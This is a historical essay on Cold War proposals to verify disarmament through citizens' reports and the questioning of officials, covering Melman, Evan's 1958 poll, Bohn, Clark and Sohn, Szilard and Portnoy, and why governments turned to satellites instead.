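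His inference does hold in a weaker form. A secret programme has to hide all its parts, because inspectors need to discover only a few to expose it. One informed person could tell them by letter which factory to visit, if they had the unrestricted access to places and people that Melman wanted. But exposing a programme does not necessarily stop it, as the journalists in Weimar Germany found.

### How citizens would report

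Melman did not expect the legal duty to report to work by itself. The treaty would also give the inspectorate radio and television time and newspaper space, and inspectorate staff could take part in the work of local universities. Their main message would be that the treaty protected everyone from extermination, so breaking it was a crime against humanity. Melman hoped people who believed this would make a cheating government's position untenable.

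The inspectorate would also publish the signs of a violation, such as an order for parts that had to meet unusual limits on size, strength or temperature. A machinist who did not know what her parts were for could compare them with the published limits. The inspectorate would ask people to watch for military work in university workshops, disguised laboratories and certain kinds of accident. A cheating government would also learn from the published signs what it most needed to disguise.

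In a footnote, Melman suggested that each government give the inspectorate a list of every place where it did confidential work, whatever the reason for the secrecy. He did not connect this with citizen reporting, but the list could help if it were public. Someone who worked at a secret site could check the list and report the site if it was missing, without having to know what the site produced.

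Reports would travel by ordinary post. The inspectorate would announce an address in the capital and have a constant stream of test letters and packages sent there from all over the country. If any failed to arrive, or arrived with signs of tampering, the inspectors would know someone was interfering with the mail. Melman wanted chemists to help choose the inks, papers and adhesives for the test envelopes. Portnoy later borrowed the idea.

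The test letters would work well for detecting whether a government blocked the post, but less well for detecting whether it monitored it. Police could record who posted letters to the inspectorate and still let every letter through. If they learned to recognize the test letters, they could also leave those alone and open only real ones.

The treaty would guarantee informants automatic protection by the inspectorate. This could include temporary local security and help in moving to another country. Melman thought that courts outside the national legal systems might have to deal with violations, but he left the details to lawyers. Portnoy found it hard to see how informants could exercise their right to travel if their government was hostile. He also thought that a government's power to silence informants should not be exaggerated, since evidence that it had silenced them would itself point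 to a violation.

### Evan's poll in six countries

William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, tested whether the public would accept such a system. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries from 7 to 13 March 1958, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* ran the poll in Japan later that month. They asked three main questions:

1. Would you favour or oppose a "world-wide organization" that carried out regular inspections to stop every country, Russia and the United States among them, from making nuclear bombs or missiles?
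2. Once such a body existed, should the law make it "each person's duty to report any attempt" to build these weapons in secret?
3. Would you personally tell the body's local office if you knew that "someone" in your own country was trying "to secretly make forbidden weapons"?

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
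|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

Support was high everywhere, although only half of the British said they would report a violation. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report. The smaller samples were only rough guides to national opinion. In Japan 43 per cent of those interviewed were college graduates, and the Indian poll covered only two states and Delhi and included just 61 women.

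Evan had expected support to fall with each question, because each asked more of the respondent. It did in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but it rose in the United States. The Americans' comments help to explain the rise. Those who opposed international inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report a violation mostly said that people should obey the law.

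Portnoy thought the questionnaire was poorly designed. The third question is about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and it is unclear how many people took this to include their own government or a person acting with its authority. The American comments strengthen his objection, because a person who talks about obeying the law of the land may well be imagining a criminal whom the authorities also want to catch.

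A smaller survey by Evan supports the same conclusion. To see how people with strong views would answer, he put the questions to 32 New York members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had long campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and to 76 New York members of the American Legion, a patriotic organization that stressed military preparedness. Among the scientists, 97 per cent favoured inspection and 84 per cent would report a violation. Only 53 per cent of the Legion members favoured inspection, yet 59 per cent would report to the inspectors. Evan accepted that the respondents might have been thinking of legal duty in general rather than loyalty to something above the nation.

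The ambiguity matters because Melman had described two kinds of cheating. In one, a group that included senior officers built missiles because it thought the politicians had endangered the country by disarming. In the other, the government itself cheated. Melman judged cheating by all or part of a government the more serious danger, but a respondent could answer the third question without considering it.

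Scientists and engineers gave the most encouraging answers. Of those in the six national samples, 84 per cent said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. They would also be the most likely to recognise one. But the samples included only 51 of them, and Evan combined their answers across countries. If most of them were American, nationality could explain much of the difference, since 80 per cent of all the Americans surveyed said they would report a violation.

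Evan doubted that the answers could predict what people would do. The idea was new to them, so their opinions on it were probably weak. But he also argued that people often come to support a law after it passes, and that a treaty with the force of law would encourage them to act. He expected support to hold up or even grow, "barring government efforts to undermine the agreement". But citizen reporting would matter most when a government was making such efforts.

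Melman argued that even if only half of the people who favoured reporting acted on it, they would be a massive source of support. That is far more people than an inspectorate would need. But the poll measured the general public, and a secret programme would employ people whom the government had selected and could threaten. Melman also claimed that support on this scale could have frustrated secret arms production in Weimar Germany and Palestine. The claim is hard to accept for Palestine, where most of the people in a position to inform regarded the secret army as their own.

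A 1964 survey in Norway, which Portnoy cites, also found overwhelming support for inspection by the people and willingness to take part. The survey could not show how people would behave under pressure either.

### Melman's doubts about the Soviet sphere

Evan could not poll the Soviet Union or its allies, and Melman doubted that a poll there would have meant much. Poll answers help predict political behaviour only if people can form and express their own opinions, and can criticise the government without fear of serious reprisal. Melman thought these conditions existed in the Soviet system only to a limited degree. He added that a government that routinely used terror could force people to keep a weapons programme secret even if they resented it.

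He concluded that unless this changed, inspection by the people would be of little help in such countries, and the inspectorate would have to do almost all the work itself. This was a large concession, because the methods inspectors could use without citizens' help had the gaps his own contributors had found, and citizens could do least to fill them in the Soviet Union, the country that most worried Western governments. A treaty that relied on citizen reporting would therefore expose American violations more readily than Soviet ones.

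Melman hoped that the inspectorate's presence and repeated appeals for help might gradually make Soviet citizens more willing to cooperate. That would have given the Soviet government a reason to keep the inspectors out. Finkelstein argued in *Arms inspection* (1962) that secrecy was essential to both the Communist system of government and Soviet military strength, so the West was in effect asking Moscow to transform its system for the sake of disarmament.

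Portnoy was less pessimistic about the Soviet public. He saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens, especially scientists and engineers, would like the proposal less than people elsewhere. Some writers he cites expected an autocratic system to produce more informers than the West. He also pointed out that Soviet citizens had a strong tradition of helping to enforce the law. But that tradition involved helping the state catch other citizens, whereas Melman's plan would have them report the state to foreigners.

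## Questioning people instead of searching places

Melman's inspectors would have published an address and waited for letters. A year before his study began, Lewis Bohn had worked out a more active method: inspectors would pick people likely to know about a violation and question them. He described it in a memorandum of 12 January 1956 at RAND, a research corporation that worked largely for the US Air Force. In RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960), he proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places". In 1961 he renamed the method "knowledge detection" in a paper for Lockheed Electronics and also wrote a chapter on non-physical inspection for a book on arms control.

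If someone like the machinist writes to the inspectorate, she does something most of her colleagues do not, and the police may notice. If inspectors instead summon her for questioning along with hundreds of others, the police learn nothing from her visit. But she can then no longer protect a secret programme just by keeping quiet, because she has to tell the inspectors about it or lie to them.

### Who would answer the questions

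Jesse Orlansky of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that served the US Defense Department, described the procedure in *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (1964). He wrote that inspectors would need access to key scientists and to military and political figures who would know about troop movements, new weapons or nuclear tests because of their positions. Inspectors could identify most of these people in advance, and the treaty would let them question some of them regularly, probably chosen at random. Bohn also wanted to question people "at various levels", which presumably included technicians as well as ministers.

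If the answers suggested a violation, the inspectorate would ask to visit a particular place. Orlansky thought this could reduce the number of site visits in the Soviet Union without reducing confidence in the treaty. People could also tell inspectors about things that leave little physical evidence, such as plans for future weapons.

Inspectors could reach someone who knows of a secret weapon by questioning a modest sample of people. Suppose the inspectorate has a list of 2,000 people, 40 of whom know of such a weapon. If inspectors question 100 people from the list at random each year, the chance of questioning at least one of the 40 in any year is about 87 per cent.

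A government could respond by keeping everyone on the list ignorant of the programme. Orlansky noted that leaders need not lie about a programme if someone has kept it from them. Excluding every well-known missile engineer would presumably slow a missile programme, but a government could train new engineers. The physicist Bernard Feld, writing in Daedalus, suggested a census of specialists to show when a significant part of the scientific community had disappeared from peacetime work. He acknowledged that it would miss students who went straight into secret laboratories, because other scientists would not know them. The inspectorate might therefore need complete records of what students at advanced institutions studied and did, even though the method was meant to spare governments a search of their buildings.

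Other parts of the scheme were less demanding. Portnoy credits a 1963 article by Bowen with the idea of regular interviews for prominent scientists and engineers. Bohn himself proposed the anonymous telephone offices, for people the inspectors had not summoned. He wanted them throughout each country so that callers could stay anonymous even if the police tapped the lines. But the police could still watch the doors, so the offices would protect callers only if many people used them for other purposes.

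### A duty to answer and the right to refuse

A treaty can oblige a government to make its officials available for questioning, but making them answer truthfully is harder. Bohn also suggested national laws that would make it a crime not to report a violation. In the United States, such a law would have made questioning more difficult, because officials who had kept quiet about a violation could not have answered truthfully without admitting to a crime, and the Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. The treaty would probably have had to promise immunity to anyone who spoke.

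The same protection applied to lie detector tests. Orlansky wrote that nobody could make an American take one against his will, and he doubted that a test would work on an uncooperative person. Refusals were rare. The US Army's military police recorded 36 refusals and 4,622 completed examinations, although soldiers under suspicion may not have felt free to refuse.

A government's refusal to produce a witness differs from a witness's refusal to answer. If a government will not produce an engineer whom the treaty entitles inspectors to see, it has openly broken the treaty. If the engineer himself declines to answer, he may be hiding a missile, but he may also be protecting a legal military secret or objecting to the questions. Inspectors could reasonably respond by questioning his colleagues or asking to see where he worked. If they treated his silence as proof of a violation, any stubborn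 official could cause his country to be found in violation.

Feld thought serious inspection of weapons research would require ending secrecy in government and industrial laboratories as well as in basic science. That would have removed many innocent reasons for silence, but it would have required much of the openness that Bohr had failed to obtain.

### The lie detector as an inspector

Bohn's inspectors needed a way to tell whether people were lying, and he hoped the polygraph would help. It records breathing, blood pressure, pulse, and the skin's resistance to a small electric current. An examiner compares the person's reactions to relevant and irrelevant questions and decides whether the difference indicates deception. The polygraph can show that a question upset someone, but not why.

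Bohn knew that nobody had established how accurate the method was, and he wanted a large research programme before anyone relied on it. Ralph Gerard proposed a different use in 1961. Statesmen speaking officially for their countries would take the test to show that they meant what they said, and technicians from an opposing country or the United Nations would run it.

Orlansky finished his assessment, a secret report, in July 1962, and the Defense Department declassified most of it in May 1964. He had visited agencies that used the polygraph, talked to examiners and read the published research. Military and security agencies had given almost 200,000 examinations in ten years, largely to screen staff, but had kept no usable record of how often the results were right. Examiners told him that other evidence confirmed 95 per cent or more of their judgments, but they could not show him the data.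 When agencies rejected an applicant for lying, they usually did not investigate further, so they did not find out whether the test was wrong.

Orlansky's best figures came from the military police, who mostly investigated crimes. Their examiners saw signs of deception in 1,302 cases. Investigators got a confession or other confirmation in 944, but could not substantiate the remaining 358, or 27.5 per cent. Some of those 358 people may have been guilty, so the 27.5 per cent is not an error rate. The confessions are not clear evidence for the polygraph either, since a skilled questioner might have obtained them without it. Orlansky believed that the polygraph "works", but concluded that nobody knew how well, or how much it added to an ordinary interrogation.

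He recommended raising research spending from about $100,000 a year to about $500,000 for several years, and setting professional standards for examiners throughout the Defense Department. The research would cover ways of beating the test, including training, drugs and hypnosis. It would also examine how culture and politics affected the results, because inspectors would be testing Soviet officials in a foreign language. He thought Soviet scientists in this field were at least as good as Americans, so the Soviet Union could have studied how to defeat the test. A senior Soviet judge had called lie detectors loathsome to his country's legal ideals.

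Later reviewers were no more encouraging. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1965 that no machine or person could reliably detect lies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that tests about a specific event could separate lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection, at least when the people tested were not trained to beat them. It judged screening, where the examiner has no particular event to ask about, to be almost certainly less accurate. Routine questioning about treaty violations would resemble screening.

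### How many honest officials would fail

Even a fairly accurate test would accuse many honest people, because most officials would have nothing to hide. In an invented example, inspectors test 1,010 officials, 10 of whom are concealing a violation, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both liars and honest people.

| | Number tested | Test indicates lying | Test indicates honesty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
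| Concealing a violation | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Honest | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Total | 1,010 | 109 | 901 |

Only 9 of the 109 people who fail, about 8 per cent, are lying. A country that kept the treaty perfectly would still have about 100 officials under suspicion. The total would be weak evidence of whether the country was cheating, since chance alone could easily move it by ten either way.

According to Orlansky, a private research organisation that worked for one of the US armed services examined its own staff 4,573 times over eight years. It reported 27 employees to its security office, on grounds that included suspected communist associations and homosexuality. After the office investigated, seven lost their jobs, and the other twenty kept their jobs and security clearances.

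Orlansky argued that arms inspectors had an easier task than the police. A detective has to decide whether one suspect is guilty, so he needs a very reliable test. An inspector needs only leads and can wait until several people react to the same question before asking to visit a site. A less accurate test might therefore be enough if inspectors questioned more people.

The example supports him if the liars work together. Suppose inspectors test twenty people at one laboratory, including all ten liars. About ten of the twenty would fail, nine of them liars. If everyone there were honest, only about two would fail, and chance would produce ten or more failures less than once in 100,000 times. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent. Staff at a laboratory doing lawful secret work might all react to questions about weapons, so inspectors could find a cluster of failures where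 there was no violation. A site visit could clear the laboratory, though its government might object to one because the work is secret.

### Pool on publicity and loyalty

Orlansky also doubted that key leaders would show signs of deception when they misled foreigners for what they saw as their country's good. More sensitive instruments might not solve that problem. In an essay in Daedalus, Ithiel de Sola Pool proposed a political approach, getting governments to tell their own people that helping the inspectors was patriotic.

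Pool wanted such publicity mainly to commit the governments that issued it and make cheating harder to organise, rather than to sell disarmament to the public. In his view, a leader who persuades people of something raises expectations that then limit what he can do. His example was an American exhibition of consumer goods in Moscow. Soviet propagandists answered that their citizens had the same things, and set up a rival display of cars, televisions and housing at the entrance. Pool thought this endorsed the public's demand for better living, which competed with military production. He did not show that any money moved from weapons to consumer goods, so the example illustrates his argument but is weak evidence for it.

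He then imagined Nikita Khrushchev regularly lecturing Soviet citizens on their duty to cooperate with inspectors, with the message repeated in Soviet law and party resolutions. Some people would take it seriously, even in the army, the secret police and the party, which is the effect Portnoy later hoped for. Pool admitted the picture was "fantastic", but he thought smaller public commitments would also help. If a government instead used propaganda to turn its people against the inspectors, other countries would have reason to doubt that it accepted the treaty.

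Such speeches would do less to stop a small programme, because a government could privately tell thirty trusted people that the speeches were insincere, or that the other side had cheated first. Pool himself wrote that public promises were no assurance against deception.

Public commitments could also constrain the wrong government. Pool complained that Soviet slogans had led Americans to expect disarmament to save money, although he thought effective controls might cost more than the arms race. This expectation made it harder for the American government to ask for the money that inspection would need.

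Pool's warning about a population united against the inspectors also applies to questioning. He compared cheats with guerrillas, who can survive in small numbers if the people around them will hide them, but who need at least passive support. In a place like the Haganah's workshops, every worker could tell inspectors the same lie.

Pool did not expect the Soviet population to be so united. Melman had doubted that Soviet citizens would help inspectors much, but Pool thought that, unless the government used vigorous terror, they were at least as likely to help as people in a free country. Many distrusted the party and spoke of the government as "they", while still loving their country. As evidence, he cited Russians who slipped unsigned notes to foreign visitors, and others who criticised the government freely until a third person appeared. People who behaved like that might well have used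 Bohn's telephone offices, but they would have been less likely to talk in a formal interview, especially with a Soviet official in the room. Pool expected the Kremlin to refuse free contact at first and call it espionage.

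## Reporting as a legal duty: plans of 1958 to 1971

Pool wanted governments to persuade their people to help the inspectors. Other planners wanted the law to require people to help. They disagreed about who should impose the duty, how to treat people who kept quiet, and whether to pay informants. These choices would affect how many people wrote to the inspectorate and how many of their letters were true.

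### Clark and Sohn's reporting clauses

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, who taught law at Harvard, made reporting part of a plan to rewrite the UN Charter. Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes their proposal as a minimal world government, strong enough to abolish war but with no power over most other matters. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, and an Executive Council would replace the Security Council and its veto. National armed forces would disappear over ten years, after which only a World Peace Force would have weapons. World courts could try anyone who broke the disarmament laws, including heads of government.

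The plan would therefore have bound individuals as well as states, giving each citizen her own obligation to the United Nations. A national court could not then have reasoned, as the Reichsgericht did in Oehme's case, that a treaty binds only states.

A UN Inspection Service would supervise disarmament. Rotblat quotes two provisions on citizens' reports. The first required "any person having any information" about a violation to report all of it to the Service immediately. It also required the General Assembly to make rules on rewards for informants and on asylum for them and their families. The second forbade every nation to penalise, directly or indirectly, any person or organisation that gave the United Nations such information.

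Clark and Sohn's *World peace through world law* first appeared in 1958, but Rotblat and Portnoy both cite page 267 of the revised second edition (1960). Neither mentions whether the first edition already had the clauses on the duty to report, the rewards, the asylum and the ban on penalties, so these can be dated securely only to 1960.

Clark and Sohn's rule was worded very broadly. A machinist with a suspicion would have had to report it before he had time to check it, and to include any gossip. The judges who convicted Berthold Jacob had criticised him for not going to the German authorities first, but under the rule anyone who waited for an answer from the authorities would have broken the law. The breadth spared citizens from having to judge the evidence, but it also required them to submit worthless reports along with good ones.

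The provisions that Rotblat quotes set no penalty for failing to report. According to Partan's *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law* (1965), a separate disarmament treaty that Clark and Sohn drafted later could have supplied one. Its General Conference would decide which "acts or omissions" by individuals counted as violations, so failing to report could have become an international crime. A UN civil police force would investigate violations, and a UN Attorney-General would prosecute them in regional courts.

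### Bohn's crime of silence

Lewis Bohn left enforcement to national governments. His treaty would require each government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the international agency. Each government would also have to publicise these laws, and failure to do so would be a major violation. Inspectors could check the publicity by reading the newspapers, so a lapse would give them an early warning.

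The law would help a worker who wanted to report but feared her colleagues' disapproval, because she could tell them that she had no choice. It would do less to frighten a worker who wanted to keep quiet, because a government that was hiding missiles would hardly prosecute people for helping. The threat of prosecution would be real only if a faction had built the missiles or the government later fell. The law could even discourage people who had hesitated from reporting at all, since a late report would be a confession and the provision that Rotblat quotes offers no amnesty.

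A widely obeyed law would also produce many honest but mistaken reports. Suppose 10,000 engineers each see one puzzling order a year, and only one of those orders is for a banned missile. An engineer who is unsure risks prison by staying silent but risks little by reporting the order. If they all report, the inspectorate receives one correct report and 9,999 mistaken ones.

Partan examined how reliable national law would be in such a system. National enforcement might only punish what a government already opposed, but he thought governments were not always united, and that dissenters within them could more easily stop an action than start one. By that reasoning, Clark and Sohn's ban on penalizing informants would be easier to enforce than Bohn's law against silence. An independent court could protect an informant by stopping a prosecution, while punishing silence would require a prosecutor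 to start one. A hostile legislature might repeal either law, but doing so would openly violate the treaty.

### Szilard's million dollars

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, proposed paying informants. According to Rotblat, Szilard suggested a tax-free award of one million dollars in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961). The accused government would pay the award, and the informant would have to return it if the information was wrong.

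Szilard described a different arrangement in *On Disarmament* (1961), a paper for that year's meeting of Pugwash, a series of scientists' conferences on arms control. In this version, a presidential fund would pay the American award to anyone who disclosed a major violation. Informants could take the money abroad and live there in luxury with their families. The paper's chapter on inspection contains no rule about repayment.

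A million dollars, a small expense for a government, would be a fortune for a machinist. If 1,000 people knew of a secret programme, matching the offer to each of them would cost a billion dollars, more than Melman's estimate for an entire force of 400 missiles, so a government would have to keep them quiet through loyalty or fear.

The repayment rule would stop people from keeping money obtained with a false report, but not from guessing. A person who thought her suspicion had one chance in 10,000 of being right would still have an expected gain of $100, well above the cost of a letter. Someone with access to weapons might also hide one and then report it for the reward.

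The timing of the payment is also a problem. If the government pays at once, the informant can use the money to escape, but the government may never recover it from someone who has gone abroad and spent it. Paying only after an investigation would discourage guesses but leave an honest informant waiting in the country whose government she had accused. Rotblat later doubted that rewards were suitable, partly because they might encourage false reports.

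### A game with hidden bombs

Szilard was more worried that people would lose interest. If a country kept the treaty, its citizens would never find any bombs and would soon stop looking. He also wanted the American president to say on television that any violation would be the work of over-zealous officials, and that exposing it was patriotic. Soviet citizens might not believe a similar speech from their own leader, because they would find it hard to imagine officials acting against his orders.

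He therefore proposed a "game" in which the United States would deliberately hide some of its bombs and rockets while it was still disarming:

1. Committees of three to seven people would each hide one weapon. They could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it secret, and would receive a bonus equal to their salaries for every year it stayed hidden.
2. The government would give the international control commission a sealed, numbered envelope describing how each committee had hidden its weapon. It would add other envelopes containing blank paper.
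3. Anyone who found a weapon and reported it would receive a substantial reward. The government would then identify the matching envelope. If it could not do so, the weapon was illegal.
4. Other countries would occasionally open a random sample of envelopes, perhaps fifty, to estimate how long hidden weapons usually stayed hidden.

The game was an attempt to measure how well citizen reporting worked, which an opinion poll could not do. If it showed that citizens found half of the hidden bombs each year, a single illegal bomb would have a 25 per cent chance of staying hidden for two years. Three bombs hidden separately would have less than a 2 per cent chance of all staying hidden that long.

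Szilard argued that a government could hide illegal weapons no better than the committees hid theirs. That seems too optimistic, because a cheating government could imprison or kill people whom a committee could only threaten. The game would also reveal little about whether weapons workers would expose their own employers, because it would test whether people noticed hidden objects. One advantage, which Szilard did not mention, is that a citizen who found an illegal bomb could report it without accusing anyone, by claiming she thought it was part of the game. However, the government would have to leave real nuclear weapons with small groups who had permission to deceive everyone else about them.

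Szilard did not expect a treaty to prescribe any of this. He thought that no one drafting a treaty could foresee every way of cheating, and that the United States, the Soviet Union or China would withdraw if the others failed to convince it that they were complying. Each country that valued the treaty would therefore have to find its own way of convincing the others.

### Khrushchev's promise and the drafts of 1962

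In September 1960 a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force that reported violations to an international agency. Khrushchev "solemnly" assured him, on behalf of the Soviet government, that he accepted the idea, and added that he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". Portnoy quotes the exchange from the *New York Times* of 27 September, which did not name the scientist in that passage. The scientist may have been Szilard, although the only conversation with Khrushchev that Szilard mentions in his chapter on inspection took place on 5 October.

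That conversation was about whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to report violations. Szilard continued it privately in Moscow in December. He became convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider the idea, though Khrushchev had promised more in public. He was less sure that the government could create the necessary conditions even if it wanted to. He thought further study would probably produce a favourable answer, but he had not reached one.

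Khrushchev's promise had committed him to little, because he had accepted a principle without a text that defined the agency, the channel or the protection for informants. The two governments' detailed proposals of 1962 do not reflect that principle.

The American outline of 18 April, which the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published as *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962), assigned verification to an International Disarmament Organization. Its inspectors would have access to any place they needed to see, and no state could veto a visit. One suggestion was to divide each country into zones and inspect more of them as disarmament went on, until inspectors had covered the whole territory. The outline's summary of verification gives ordinary citizens no role.

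According to Partan, the second stage of the American plan called for national laws that imposed "legal obligations on individuals and organizations" in support of the treaty, with penalties for breaking them. Governments could have included a duty to report, but the clause did not require one. The Soviet draft treaty told each state to make it a crime for individuals or organisations to try to rebuild nuclear weapons. Merely knowing of such an attempt would not have broken that law. Partan found that neither draft went beyond traditional national enforcement, so neither appears to have contained a duty to report to an international body.

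The idea then dropped out of official discussion. Portnoy noted that a 1968 book by D. W. Wainhouse, which tried to examine every verification procedure negotiators had discussed since the Second World War, contained no hint of it.

### Galtung's objection to legal thinking

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung sustained interest in the idea among peace researchers. The 1964 Norwegian survey that Portnoy cites was his. Portnoy gives no percentages or question wording, so the result is hard to compare with William Evan's poll, and it is unclear whether Norwegians were thinking of violations by their own government.

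In *Two Approaches To Disarmament*, Galtung (1967) argued that negotiators were copying domestic law by seeking rules, detectives, judges and punishments. Because they distrusted one another, he said, they could always find a loophole in the controls. He thought many controls probably produced cheating instead of preventing it. He also opposed punishing a whole nation for a violation, and preferred to punish the individuals responsible if anyone had to be punished.

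Galtung thought this legal outlook made negotiators overlook other ways to encourage disarmament, such as moral commitment, rewards for compliance, unilateral steps, and people's inspection of their own governments. Clark, Sohn and Bohn had tried to fit citizen reporting into the legal system he criticised. But his approach still needs law, because a citizen might report a violation for moral reasons and her government could imprison her if she had no legal protection.

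The historical evidence that controls cause cheating is weak. Portnoy quotes a 1968 study of arms treaties between the world wars, in which R. D. Burns found more violations of treaties with elaborate inspection than of those that relied on national integrity. Burns's explanation was that states tended to break treaties imposed on them, as at Versailles, and mostly kept those they had negotiated freely.

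### Portnoy's three-step filter

Portnoy wanted a scheme that governments might find easier to accept. He dropped the rewards, the criminal penalties and the walk-in offices, and relied on ordinary mail that other countries could test. The scheme required communication only from citizens to the international authority. Each government could veto messages from the authority to its citizens, so that the authority could not spread any ideology other than arms control.

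The veto would weaken the scheme. Portnoy expected the authority to teach people the signs of a violation, but a cheating government could veto any advertisement that described its violation. If the veto also covered private letters, the authority could not ask an informant for a serial number or drawing that would show whether she was right.

To deal with false reports, Portnoy borrowed the procedure of the European Commission on Human Rights. The Commission first decided whether to accept an application, then heard the accused government and tried to reach a settlement, and resorted to sanctions only if that failed. The applications it received from 1953 to September 1970 break down as follows:

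| What happened to the applications | Approximate number |
|---|---:|
| Received by the Commission | 4,600 |
| Declared inadmissible without asking the government to comment | 4,400 |
| Rejected after the government had commented | 150 |
| Remaining | 53 |

The Commission combined 39 of the last 53 because they raised the same issue.

Portnoy's version had three similar steps:

1. The authority would forward reports about one country to its main rival, which would compare them with its own satellite pictures and other intelligence and drop those that seemed baseless.
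2. If a report caused serious concern, the accused government would have to explain itself. It could submit documents and, if necessary, allow an inspection.
3. If it could neither disprove the violation nor correct it, it would face sanctions.

The European figures show that a filter can handle many complaints without constant crises. The Commission received about 270 applications a year and asked governments to respond to only about a dozen. But a hostile government could easily send more than 270 false reports in a week.

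The figures are little help in judging whether a filter can tell true reports from false ones. The Commission could reject many applications on formal grounds, such as anonymity or the applicant's failure to go through the national courts first. It did not have to find out whether a secret factory existed, as an inspectorate would. Its 95 per cent rejection rate also does not show how many good complaints it turned away. An inspectorate that wrongly rejected one report might miss the only warning of a violation.

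Portnoy's first step would work best for reports about missile sites and tests, which a rival could check against satellite pictures. It would be least effective for laboratories and production lines, where he expected citizens to be most useful, because satellite pictures could not confirm or refute those reports. The rival would have to either drop a report that might be true or demand an inspection based only on a letter.

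The rival might also act in its own interests, demanding inspections in order to spy or dropping a true report to avoid revealing how much it already knew. Portnoy recognised part of this problem but argued that a country that had freely joined the treaty would want it to last and would avoid unreasonable demands. He admitted that international politics was often less logical. A rival might think an inspection essential while the accused government saw it only as espionage.

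His filter would also be dangerous for informants. The authority would pass the machinist's letter to a foreign adversary, which might later show it to her own government and ask for an explanation. Even without her name, the details could identify her if only a few people knew them. Removing the details would protect her but make the report harder to check. The filter might keep some false reports from causing trouble, but it could not reliably identify true ones and might discourage people from sending them.

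### A trial on multiple warheads

Portnoy proposed trying the scheme with a ban on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. MIRVs worried arms controllers because a country could use them to greatly increase its striking power without adding missiles, which might tempt it to attack first. The United States had begun to deploy them on land and planned to put them on submarines in January 1971. The Soviet Union was still testing them.

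He wanted to ban both tests and deployment. Remote sensors could detect tests, and without tests the Soviet Union could not trust its new warheads enough to deploy them in dangerous numbers. The main check on the United States would be its openness, since congressional debates, budgets, contracts and newspapers would probably reveal continued deployment. Citizens would add some assurance about what was inside the missiles, which satellites could not show.

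The two governments would publish the agreement regularly in their newspapers and post test letters inside each other's territory. Staff borrowed from the UN Secretary-General would receive and sort the mail. Each government would check the reports about the other and could raise them at the strategic arms talks.

This was a sensible place to start, because neither side would depend mainly on citizens. But few civilians would know how many warheads a deployed missile carried. The people most likely to know were missile crews and the technicians who fitted the warheads, and governments could pick them for loyalty. The SALT I agreements of 1972 did not limit multiple warheads, and the two governments appear never to have tried Portnoy's scheme.

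## Why governments did not adopt citizen reporting

No government appears to have formally refused citizen reporting, and Khrushchev even accepted it in public. Portnoy wrote in 1971 that politicians and academics had "almost completely ignored" the idea since the late 1950s. American officials' published accounts of their work support his claim.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was the office most likely to have studied citizen reporting. The agency's history of its work under President Johnson, from 1963 to 1969, describes its scientific, military, political and economic research at length but lists no study of the idea. Much of the scientific research was on replacing people with unmanned sensors. Staff who worked on sensors were sceptical even of the agency's own economists, who hoped to verify treaties through economic data, and would probably have thought less of reports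 from citizens. The agency also paid Johns Hopkins University to study the international bodies that might verify a treaty. The 1968 book by Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and Hughes, in which Portnoy found no hint of citizen reporting, seems to have come from that contract. Internal files may contain an argument against the idea, but officials do not seem to have made one publicly.

Any explanation therefore has to rely on what governments did instead. They may have dropped the idea when they gave up on general and complete disarmament, or satellites may have made it unnecessary. Governments may have been unwilling to let citizens decide when to disclose a secret, or may have feared that open countries would reveal more than closed ones. They may also have expected false reports to cause repeated crises.

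### The retreat from complete disarmament

The American agency spent its first two years mostly on general and complete disarmament. By the end of 1963, step-by-step measures looked more realistic because of three small agreements: the partial test ban, the "hot line" between Washington and Moscow, and a UN resolution against weapons of mass destruction in space. The plan for complete disarmament remained on offer, but the agency turned its research to goals it might reach in 10 to 20 years. This weakened the case for citizen reporting, because most of its supporters had designed it for a world in which a few hidden weapons would matter a great deal.

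Soviet policy also tied citizen reporting to complete disarmament. As Finkelstein describes it, Moscow wanted control to go no further than disarmament did. In 1962 it refused inspection under a test ban, which would not reduce anyone's weapons, but it promised unrestricted control once states had disarmed completely and had nothing left to hide. Khrushchev's promise of 1960 fits this policy, since he would not have had to give anything up until disarmament began.

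The timing counts against this explanation, however. The American and Soviet plans of 1962 left out citizen reporting even though negotiators were still interested in complete disarmament, the kind of treaty it was meant for. Ten years later, the Biological Weapons Convention banned a class of weapons that satellites could not see, but it gave citizens no part in checking compliance and set up no inspectorate.

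Portnoy responded by proposing to separate citizen reporting from complete disarmament and try it on multiple warheads. The method allowed this, so its link with the older plans can explain why it lost supporters, but not why both governments passed over a more modest version.

### What satellites made possible

Throughout the 1960s the United States insisted on on-site inspection of strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused it. Shearer (1984), in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, credits satellites with ending the deadlock. Satellites could photograph missile silos, submarines and aircraft, which negotiators counted instead of warheads. The SALT I agreements became possible only after the United States dropped its demand for inspectors.

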